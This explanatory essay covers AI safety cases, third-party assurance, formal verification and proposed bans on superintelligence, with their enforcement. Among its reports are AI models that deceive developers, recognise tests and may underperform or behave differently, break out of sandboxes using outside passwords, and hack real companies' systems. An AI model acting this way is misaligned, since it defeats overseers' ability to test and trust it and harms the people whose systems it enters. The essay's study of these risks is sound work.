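A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The safety case for this assistant could be as short as four claims: the assistant missed 1% of emergencies while the nurses missed 2%, future patients will resemble past ones, a nurse will catch some of the remaining mistakes, and the clinics will notice if performance drops.

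The assistant's good results on old records could be misleading for two reasons. The records include patients' answers to a nurse, who may have heard them gasping and asked about chest pain. The assistant did well when it had those answers, but it may never ask the question itself. The records may also miss some emergencies, because a patient who went home and died in another city could still be recorded as routine.

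Small numbers are another problem. Perhaps only 30 of the 500 emergencies were heart attacks in women under 50, and the assistant caught them all. If nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. With 30 trials that is 10%, so the assistant could miss as many as one such heart attack in ten. The nurse's review may not help much, since someone who has just read 200 correct answers tends to read the next one less carefully. Parents will also ask about their children, though the company's claim covers only adults.

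A score of 99% would not show any of this. Writing the argument down lets the outside doctor see which steps to challenge.

### How testing, auditing and certification differ

*Testing* means running a system and recording what it does, as the company did with the 10,000 records. In an *audit*, someone compares a system or a company with set criteria and reports what they find. *Certification* is a formal statement, usually from an accredited body, that something meets a published standard. A safety case can draw on all three, but it also has to explain why together they show that the system is acceptably safe in a particular place. The triage assistant could pass its tests, satisfy an auditor and hold a certificate, and still be dangerous at a clinic where most patients speak Polish.

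*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows a further distinction from accounting, between audit and assurance. An audit mainly examines results, usually after a system is in use, and tends to focus on finding fault. Assurance also examines the development process, begins while that process is under way, and is meant to help developers improve the system.

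### A trial of outside assurance

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a process for outside experts to assess many kinds of AI system. The assessor interviews everyone from executives to users, collects data and code, and grades each stage of the project from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for how people worked and once for what they produced. The assessor also gives the whole system one of four overall ratings. The lowest means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge, which is a sensible option because the assessor would otherwise have to guess.

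The researchers tried the process on two real systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private firm had already scrapped. They interviewed four employees and learned that executives had pushed for the tool largely to show that the business was doing something with AI. Nobody had properly consulted the people who were supposed to use it, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The second system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. They interviewed seven people, and one user said there was no way to get concrete information about the tool's effect on the people it was meant to help. Three different teams had worked on the project, so some knowledge of earlier decisions had been lost.

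Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance heard a ten-minute presentation of the process and mostly thought it was comprehensive and usable. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. Another thought the process was less suited to general-purpose AI.

The study by Kim and colleagues is modest evidence that outsiders can find real problems by asking good questions, and that they should ask them early. It provides little evidence on whether assurance makes systems safer. Kim and colleagues did not collect either system's data, performance results or documentation, so they barely tested the half of the process that deals with outcomes. They also did not interview anyone who needed housing. They acknowledge most of these limits and call the work exploratory. Part of the funding came from a research centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance.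 Still, most other tools for responsible AI have less support. An earlier review found that about two thirds of them came with no evidence that they were usable or effective.

### What safety engineers find missing

British regulators formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems have since used them too. From about 2024, AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute began writing outlines of safety cases for frontier models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that these outlines use the term "safety case" but omit much of the method.

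Feakins and colleagues at the University of York mainly criticise the timing of safety cases for frontier AI. A traditional safety case begins when engineers start designing a system and continues until they retire it. The outlines for frontier AI focus on release, and their evidence of safety is that testers could not find anything wrong with the finished model. Feakins and colleagues point out that nobody trusts an aircraft just because it didn't crash on its test flights. Engineers test aircraft engines by firing birds at them, but they also make hundreds of earlier choices to reduce the chance of an accident. For an AI model, those choices would include what to remove from the training data and whether to use a design that hides the model's reasoning.

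The outlines also lack a systematic list of hazards. They focus on a few catastrophic dangers, such as help with weapons, and it is unclear who should decide what else belongs on the list. Another gap is *residual risk*, the risk that remains after developers have done what they can. In a nuclear plant, a particular person or organisation has to accept that risk and answer for it. British regulators expect them to keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the gain.

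The last gap is in the reasoning from evidence to claim. One outline cites test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why those results are enough. The triage company would make the same mistake if it cited its 10,000 records and concluded that its system was safe, without explaining why the records justify that conclusion.

Feakins and colleagues sketch a better version. Its main claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophe in a given setting. Under that claim, it addresses two hazards, weapons information and *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well only because it is hiding other aims. It lists controls for each hazard during development, at release and afterwards. For weapons, the developer filters the training data, trains the model to refuse, checks who its customers are and monitors what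 they do. The evidence for most of these controls is written as an X% improvement, with no figure given for X.

The blanks are reasonable in an illustration, but they would be hard to fill in. Someone would have to measure how often a model deceives people and decide what rate is acceptable. The method would help by making a developer's reasoning easier to challenge, but it can't supply measurements that nobody knows how to make. The York researchers themselves expect many of safety engineering's quantitative techniques to be hard to apply to frontier AI.

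Feakins and colleagues also discuss a more basic objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He thinks that safety cases have a bad effect on how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His concern is understandable, because someone whose job is to argue that a product is safe will usually find a way to do so. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout a project, and that engineers have long used the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only rubber-stamp a decision. This answers the objection in principle, but the problem has persisted through sixty years of practice.

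### Two dangerous systems among 83

Some residual risk comes from testing errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regulator examines 100 AI systems, 10 of which are dangerous. Its tests catch 80% of the dangerous systems and wrongly stop 10% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Stopped | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Approved | 2 | 81 | 83 |

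Before the tests, the chance that any one system was dangerous was 10%. For an approved system it is 2/83, or about 2.4%.

Whether that is good enough depends on what a dangerous system does. Suppose the systems approve refunds for online shops. A safe one earns its buyer £1 million, and a dangerous one loses £5 million before it is switched off. With testing, the approved systems are worth 81 − 10 = £71 million, even with two dangerous ones among them. Without tests, all the systems together would be worth 90 − 50 = £40 million, and with a ban, nothing. Assurance is clearly the best policy in this case. The shops can recover from the losses, and the regulator can study the two failures to improve its tests.

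Now suppose each dangerous system has a 10% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. Without tests, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With tests, it is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The tests are as accurate as before and remove most of the risk, but hardly anyone would accept a 19% chance of such a catastrophe in exchange for 81 useful products.

If a second round of testing caught 80% of the remaining dangerous systems, the expected number would fall from 2 to 0.4. But it may not catch that many if it has the same weaknesses as the first round. If the two systems passed the first round because they could tell they were being tested, they would probably pass the second too.

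The example also includes two numbers that a real regulator of frontier AI would not have. One is the share of systems that are dangerous. If 50% of systems were dangerous rather than 10%, the same tests would approve 55 systems, and 10 of those (18%) would be dangerous. The other is the share of dangerous systems that the tests catch. Researchers can deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether testers notice, but a model that became dangerous by accident might hide it differently.

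### A proof about software and a judgement about a model

Two cases from autumn 2026 show how widely the strength of assurance can vary. The first concerns *formal verification*, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has some exactly stated property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Such work used to take experts years, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs took a few weeks.

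The proofs cover 239 small test programs built from the libraries. They establish that each program will finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Testers could never try all those inputs, because the possible 100-byte inputs alone outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts Claude's output at a billion lines of proof code. No person could read that much, but a small, well-studied program called a kernel checked it, so no one has to trust Claude.

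The guarantee is also narrow. It applies to a mathematical model of one type of chip and of the Linux operating system, and to programs that do one thing at a time. A library that never crashes could still give the wrong answer to every question. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that AI has made proofs easier to produce, so the hard part is now describing what a program should do and choosing the right assumptions. Keles is very optimistic about the technique but says that verified systems can still have bugs.

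Describing the right property is harder still for an AI model. "Never crashes" has an exact meaning, but "never sends a heart attack patient home" is hard to state exactly in terms of the billions of numbers inside a neural network, and "never tries to escape human control" is even harder. Proofs can help with the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that is supposed to keep it off the internet, but they can't yet show what goals the model has.

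The second case is Anthropic's own assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has weaker safeguards and is available only to approved organisations. Anthropic judged that Mythos had a low risk of behaving unsafely when the stakes are high.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published a few months earlier, sets out the company's reasoning about earlier models in a form much like a safety case. Eight numbered claims support its conclusion, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, that severe and pervasive misalignment (aims that conflict with what the developer intended) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. These claims are worded in terms such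 as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated", whereas the software proofs establish that something cannot happen. Anthropic lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Mythos 5.2 often recognises that it may be in a test. Anthropic ran an automated audit in which one AI system examined the model's internal activity and another scored the results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts, the scores linked a sense of being tested to something the model chose to do, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In a test described in the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

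Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave at work if the model suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges this. It also reports that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside that environment in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. That is a big improvement, but nobody can say how much of it would remain if the model were sure that no one was watching.

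A model can be aware that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Such a model can still be tested reliably, and Anthropic tries to train Claude to be like that. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much Mythos 5.2's awareness affects its behaviour, or in which direction. That estimate is needed to infer from good behaviour in tests that the model will behave well outside them.

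In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment is low. But he describes Anthropic's risk assessments in general as "a function of vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement call. He thinks most of those calls are good. For biological weapons, he asks what test score would have changed Anthropic's decision. This is a fair criticism, because a test can hardly stop a product if nobody has decided in advance what counts as failing. He also disputes Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research, since outside evaluators had estimated days earlier that AI was almost doubling the speed of research at the company.

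Judgement can still respond to evidence, as it should in step 7 of the triage example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, an earlier version, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, because AI models had misbehaved in a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

### Who does the checking

Anthropic assessed its own model, and it needs revenue from its models to pay for computing. Its staff may be sincere, but they work for a company that loses money every week it delays a release, and a rival may be about to release something better.

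Preparing material for outside reviewers can uncover incidents that a developer's own search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while compiling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts contained the fourth case, which dated from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

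An outsider still needs enough access to check a company's account. For frontier models, that means access to training records, internal logs and unreleased versions, which companies worry will leak. In the trial by Kim and colleagues, outsiders struggled to get evidence even about a tool for tagging documents. Amodei's offer to give evaluators the same access as employees would solve much of the access problem if other companies matched it and could not withdraw it after an unwelcome report.

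The reliability of assurance also depends on who pays for it. Companies often choose and pay the people who check them, and a checker who fails too many clients may lose business. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

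AI regulators could copy the central fund fairly easily. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and many of their staff know people at the companies or hope to work there.

Official checkers can also be too close to a company. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and its officials did not fully understand the software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A government with the power to block an AI model may face even stronger pressure to approve it, from investors, the armed forces and fear of China.

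### Whether AI can learn the way aviation did

Defenders of assurance can reply that every safety system looked poor at the start. In 1954, two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air. Investigators repeatedly pressurised a Comet's body in a water tank until the metal failed from fatigue, and manufacturers everywhere changed how they designed aircraft. Similarly, after thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, harmed thousands of babies around 1960, governments demanded much better evidence before a drug went on sale. Companies now test a new drug on a few dozen people before giving it to thousands, and doctors keep reporting side effects afterwards. Banning the Comet in 1950 would have saved its passengers, but engineers would have learned about metal fatigue in airliners more slowly.

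This reply is strong for commercial adoption. If the clinics start with one site and keep nurses on hand, they will soon discover which questions the triage assistant fails to ask. AI companies may learn about common faults faster than aircraft makers did, because people have so many conversations with chatbots that a one-in-a-million mistake will turn up quickly.

Learning from accidents works less well for frontier development, because it requires accidents that people notice and survivors who can investigate them. A plane crash is hard to miss, but a model that deceives its developers may appear to work properly. A dangerous system might also behave well in every ordinary conversation and misbehave once, when it had a chance of succeeding, so a billion good conversations would be poor evidence of what it would do on that occasion.

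People also have less time to learn from each AI model than from each airliner. An airliner stays in service for decades, and its successor obeys the same physics. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic counts its experience with earlier models as evidence that newer ones are unlikely to be severely misaligned. That is reasonable when the new model is only a little more capable. But Anthropic also acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Experience with earlier models would be least useful after such a change, just when people most needed it.

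The incidents of 2026 show that small AI accidents can teach people something about larger ones. Models broke into real systems, the damage was limited, and developers examined their own records more closely. But those lessons came from existing models, which researchers could keep studying for years under a ban on building stronger ones. Anyone who uses aviation to argue against that ban has to show that the next lessons can come only from more dangerous systems, and that people will still be able to apply them after the first serious accident.

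## What a ban would forbid and how it could be enforced

Under a ban on building stronger models, researchers could still study existing models and customers could still use them. Other kinds of ban would affect customers more.

A government can ban a *use* of AI. The EU's AI Act forbids some kinds of social scoring, for example, but companies can still sell the same models for writing letters. A government can also ban a *type of system*, such as superintelligence, whatever its intended use. Or it can ban training above a *compute threshold*, a legal limit on the computation used to train a model, measured in operations (single additions or multiplications).

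Some proposals target a line of research. In November 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. A day earlier, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the evaluator METR had published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

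Others want to stop companies from *building data centres*. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to do this in March 2026 (U.S. Senate, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, 2026). It would halt construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

| What the ban forbids | Example | Effect on a law firm's existing chatbot | An obvious way round it |
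|---|---|---|---|
| A use | Some social scoring | None, unless the firm does the forbidden thing | Do it secretly with a legal model |
| A type of system | Superintelligence | None, if the definition leaves the chatbot out | Claim that a new system falls outside the definition |
| Training above a compute threshold | New models that take more than 10²⁴ operations | It keeps working, but a stronger successor may be illegal | Find methods that need less computation |
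| A line of research | Using AI to build better AI | None at first | Do the research in private |
| Building data centres | A halt to new sites | It may become slower or dearer as demand grows | Build abroad |

A ban on data centres conflicts most directly with commercial adoption, because running models for more customers takes more chips. A ban on training avoids this conflict, because any number of businesses could go on using finished models. High adoption would probably create a larger lobby against a training ban, but it would not make the ban impossible.

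### A treaty that limits training

In outline, the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but not for smaller runs.

These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum. They chose a low maximum because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and better methods will let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computation.

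The law firm could keep its chatbot, but the supplier could not train a larger successor. Without retraining, the chatbot's answers would not reflect later court rulings unless the supplier connected it to a search engine. Many firms would probably still pay for such a chatbot. Developers that had signed computing contracts because they expected rapid growth would be in serious trouble.

The treaty would also move AI chips into places where inspectors can watch them. Elsewhere, nobody could keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A rough calculation shows what this would allow. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them do 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week. To reach 10²⁴, they would need

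10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 6.25 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about two years. A university could therefore run small experiments on its own machines, but it would take a very long time to break the main rule.

A cheater could link a hundred such groups over the internet and, if the connections did not slow them down, finish the forbidden run in about a week. The chips would cost around $50 million, which is not much for a government or a large company. So the limit of 16 works only if the authorities know where most of the chips are.

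Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies and police to find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections that one country can demand of another. Factories would report new chips as they made them. At first, inspectors would have constant physical access to the monitored sites to tell whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this checking and allow fewer inspections.

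Limits on training would not be enough, because researchers could keep finding better methods. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or that would help people evade the inspectors. Officials would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find out who was still doing restricted research.

The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, which other powerful states could join. The halt would last until people could develop superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The council would presumably judge when that was, and its two founding members might disagree, especially if one thought it was better placed to win the race that followed.

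Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under a ban, the world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and investors would lose money. They also accept that the powers involved create some risk of authoritarian rule. They think a ban is still worth it because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. They don't think governments are ready to sign.

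### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It combines a permanent ban, a pause and a system of official approval.

The permanent ban is on superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the plan, defines this as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could do so with easy modification. The bill they introduced seems to set a higher bar. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats people in most domains or tasks. A system that only equalled people at a wide range of office work would meet the summary's definition but not the bill's. The ban also covers any system that could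 plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if it were bad at everything else.

The pause covers "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. Stan explains that it would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore shorten the pause by hiring quickly and writing lax rules, or prolong it by leaving some posts empty.

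After the pause, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This part of the bill is close to assurance, so the bill's supporters need only believe that testing is not enough for superintelligence, not that it is useless.

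The department would also monitor the strongest systems from development onwards and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as the ability to defeat a shutdown command. If anyone built a superintelligence, the department would supervise its destruction, though it is unclear how officials would destroy something that could outwit them. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare with the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the government dissolves it.

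The most far-reaching rule would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of what the bill calls "precursor" characteristics. Reason reports that these are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. They include a system's ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, to get round restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

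Some existing AI systems appear to have several of these traits. They write most of the code at the major AI companies, and they broke into real companies' computers in 2026. Any chatbot that can bluff at poker can arguably deceive a human. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that the sponsors' own press release described today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research.

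Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI. A court might also decide that a system can "automate" AI research only if it does the whole job without people. But the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so a cautious company might withdraw a product rather than wait for a court to interpret the word, and the law firm could lose its chatbot. A ban on frontier development can leave existing AI alone only if its drafters write it to do so.

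The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies support it. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar said in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement might win some Republican support in the next Congress.

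ITIF (2026), a think tank that promotes innovation, calls the bill a "profound mistake" because stronger AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. This objection does not depend on whether AI adoption is inevitable. It is stronger if the ban would work, because an effective ban would prevent more of these possible benefits than a failed one.

### How to define what is forbidden

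A law could forbid anyone to build a system that beats people at most tasks. But before training starts, neither the developer nor the regulator knows exactly how capable the system will be. They find out by testing the finished model, which is too late if the law was meant to stop anyone from building it. Murder laws also forbid an outcome, but people usually know beforehand that what they are about to do will kill someone.

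"Most tasks" is also hard to apply to a finished system. Someone has to write a list of tasks, and a model might beat people at 55 out of 100 on one list and 45 out of 100 on another. The developer would prefer the second list. A model that recognised the test might also do badly on purpose, and the regulator would then approve a system that the law was meant to catch.

A ban could try to deal with this by forbidding precursor traits, which are warning signs. That would let a regulator act earlier, but the earlier the sign, the more likely ordinary systems are to have it. For example, a rule against models that can do all of AI research unaided would not affect today's chatbots, but it might not apply to any model until weeks before superintelligence. Forbidding models that greatly speed up AI research would leave more time, but it may also forbid programming tools that thousands of companies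 already use.

A compute threshold is much easier to apply in advance. A developer has to decide roughly how many chips to use and for how long, and a regulator can check the calculation. But computation measures how much work went into a model, not what the model can do. A weather model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would count as "advanced" under the Sanders–Casar bill, although the worst it could do is produce a wrong forecast. A much smaller model trained on the genetic codes of viruses might help someone start a pandemic.

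Better methods make any fixed threshold less reliable over time. Suppose the computation needed to reach some dangerous ability halves every nine months, as Erdil and Besiroglu found for performance in computer vision. A model that needs 8 × 10²⁵ operations today would need 10²⁵ after 27 months. A month later it would fall below a threshold of 10²⁵ and no longer count as advanced. The regulator could lower the threshold, but the ban would then cover more harmless models.

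Legislators do not agree on the right number either. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, defines advanced AI as a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises American bills. That is ten times the figure in the Sanders–Casar bill and a hundred times the maximum in the treaty by Scher and colleagues. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be illegal under the treaty, subject to the Sanders–Casar pause and not "advanced" under S. 2938. These differences are less worrying because the rules have different purposes. A threshold that determines who goes to prison should be more exact than one that tells officials which models to examine.

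The best approach is probably to use both kinds of definition. Officials would examine every model above a compute threshold and forbid those with specified dangerous abilities. They would still miss dangerous models below the threshold and depend on tests. Under S. 2938, the energy secretary could propose a new definition for Congress to approve, but if approval took a year, the definition might be out of date by then.

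The word "superintelligence" has become less clear. Roll Call reports that in September 2026 President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. Executive Order 14434 led the Census Bureau to call ordinary AI "Super Intelligence" in its survey of businesses that October. NIST, the US standards agency, also uses the name for its general work on AI research, testing and standards on its web page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated at the end of September 2026.

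An executive order can change the words federal agencies use, but not a definition in an Act of Congress. If the Sanders–Casar bill passed, courts would apply the bill's definition. Voters are more likely than courts to be confused. In the Census Bureau's new vocabulary, about a quarter of American businesses already use "superintelligence", so a ban on it sounds like a ban on the software in their offices.

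### Why ControlAI opposes a ban on data centres

ControlAI campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but it does not welcome every ban that would slow AI down. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour give two reasons for opposing a ban on new data centres in the United States.

Some people think a ban on new data centres would not work, because companies could use the ones they already have, build new ones abroad or put more effort into better training methods. Training OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 may have cost $43,000 in 2019, but training an equivalent model now costs about $73. Some of that fall must come from cheaper and faster chips rather than better methods. Even so, a company with existing data centres can go on building stronger models for some time.

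They also think the ban would weaken the United States while China carried on. Leahy and Alfour distinguish between superintelligence and its "precursors", the chips, tools and existing AI systems that help people to build it. (Sanders and Casar use the same word for traits of a system.) Precursors are useful in science, business and war, so a country that gives them up alone loses those benefits. ControlAI wants agreements on precursors to come into force only when enough countries have joined. But it thinks a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because nobody could control it and it would threaten the country that built it.

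Applied to the earlier example of a race, Leahy and Alfour's claim is that winning is worth nothing. A government that agrees has no reason to race, but one that expects to control its superintelligence will regard a national ban as a much bigger sacrifice than a ban on data centres. The distinction therefore depends on whether superintelligence can be controlled, and governments disagree about that.

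ControlAI's argument about better methods also makes its own proposed ban harder to enforce. If a company can reach superintelligence with its existing data centres, inspectors won't detect this by counting new ones. They would have to find out what the chips in the existing ones are doing. ControlAI accepts that an international ban would need strict monitoring, but describing that monitoring in terms of data centres understates how strict it would have to be.

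*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a bill in Britain would also ban superintelligence. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

### Whether governments could enforce it

One reason to think a ban could be enforced is that frontier AI needs so much equipment. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy 100,000 chips for about four months. The chips would use roughly 150 megawatts, as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes. An operation of that size is hard to hide from neighbours or spy satellites.

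Few companies can supply the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print their finest patterns. Governments that controlled these companies' sales could learn where nearly all new advanced chips went. Chips already sold are harder to find, and China is working on its own supply.

A national ban would be easier to enforce than an international treaty. The American companies at the frontier are well known, and thousands of their employees could report a violation. An engineer who faced 20 years in prison might well refuse to take part. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody made others stop, the next developer might catch up within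 a couple of years.

They expect most hold-out states to join under pressure from two superpowers. The coalition could offer them security and access to AI for permitted uses, and threaten them with sanctions, visa bans and a loss of chips. If all this failed, it could disrupt their AI projects. Leahy and Alfour likewise believe that countries have a right to defend themselves against one that is trying to build superintelligence. The threat of disruption may be credible against a small country with one large data centre, but acting on it against a nuclear power could start a war. The coalition would have to weigh that risk against the danger of leaving the data centre running.

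Secret projects are harder to deal with, though a project does not have to be perfectly visible for a ban to work. Suppose, with invented figures, that the authorities have three ways to find one: electricity use, records of chip sales and whistleblowers. Each has a 30% chance of success in any year, and they fail independently. The chance that a project lasting two years escapes is

0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12,

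so the authorities would find it 88% of the time. Most companies would not risk prison at those odds.

A government could put the chips on a military base with its own power station, buy them through a friendly company and employ only people whose families it could threaten. The three detection methods would then tend to fail together, and the real chance of escaping detection would be well above 12%. A government that expected to dominate the world if it succeeded might accept even a high chance of discovery.

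Inspectors also have to recognise forbidden work. Scher and colleagues want them to distinguish inference from training. This used to be fairly simple, but developers now do much of their training by letting a model attempt thousands of problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. The chips are doing inference while the model makes its attempts, so an inspector might need to see whether anyone later changes the numbers inside the model. That requires closer access than developers or armies like to give.

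Better methods are the most serious difficulty, because a secret project that needs a tenth of the computation can use fewer chips, which are easier to hide, or finish sooner. In the invented example, a project lasting one year instead of two would escape detection 34% of the time. The treaty restricts research for this reason. But a researcher can think of a new method and test it on a small model without telling anyone, since the treaty allows unmonitored training runs below 10²² operations.

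Restricting research would still slow progress, but it would be unpleasant to enforce. Officials would have to question scientists about their work and decide which mathematics was too dangerous to discuss, and American courts might find that some of the restrictions violated the right to free speech. A ban on training runs could avoid these problems as long as methods improved slowly, but it would probably become harder to enforce as these improvements accumulated and chips spread.

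A strict ban is therefore most credible against the large companies that now lead the field, and least credible against a determined government with its own chips. Scher and colleagues think their treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in late 2025. That seems plausible for a delay of several years if the United States and China both wanted the treaty to work, but it is much less certain for the decades that Scher and colleagues say may be necessary.

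### What the polls say about support

Many Americans are worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (reported by Our World in Data in November).

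Neither question mentions a ban. A person who thinks AI is developing too fast may want compulsory tests, higher taxes on data centres, a treaty with China or no new law at all. Suppose that, of 100 adults, 64 think AI is developing too fast. Of those, 30 want stricter testing, 20 want an international ban and 14 want an immediate national ban. Then 34 of the 100 want some kind of ban, but only 14 would support a bill that applied to the United States alone.

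Campaigners on the dangers of AI are similarly divided. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is open to a temporary pause and certain that the country needs an AI agency, but he opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and unilateral. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports. ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence but not data centres. A poll about concern over AI would presumably not show these differences, because all of them would say they were very concerned.

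The answers would also depend on what the question left out. People are likely to say yes if asked "Should the government ban machines that could escape human control?" They might answer differently if the question mentioned prison sentences, slower medical research and the chance that China would carry on developing such machines. Asking about "superintelligence" might also change their answer, because the government now uses that term for chatbots.

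Worry about AI can still help a ban pass. Casar's hope of Republican votes for a narrow bill is more reasonable when most Republican voters think AI is developing too fast. But voters who worry about AI may still care more about rent or health insurance on election day, and if they do, legislators can ignore the worry fairly safely. A poll would measure support better if it described a specific ban and its main drawbacks, then asked people whether they would vote against a candidate who opposed the ban.

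## Rules that forbid a system until it is shown to be safe

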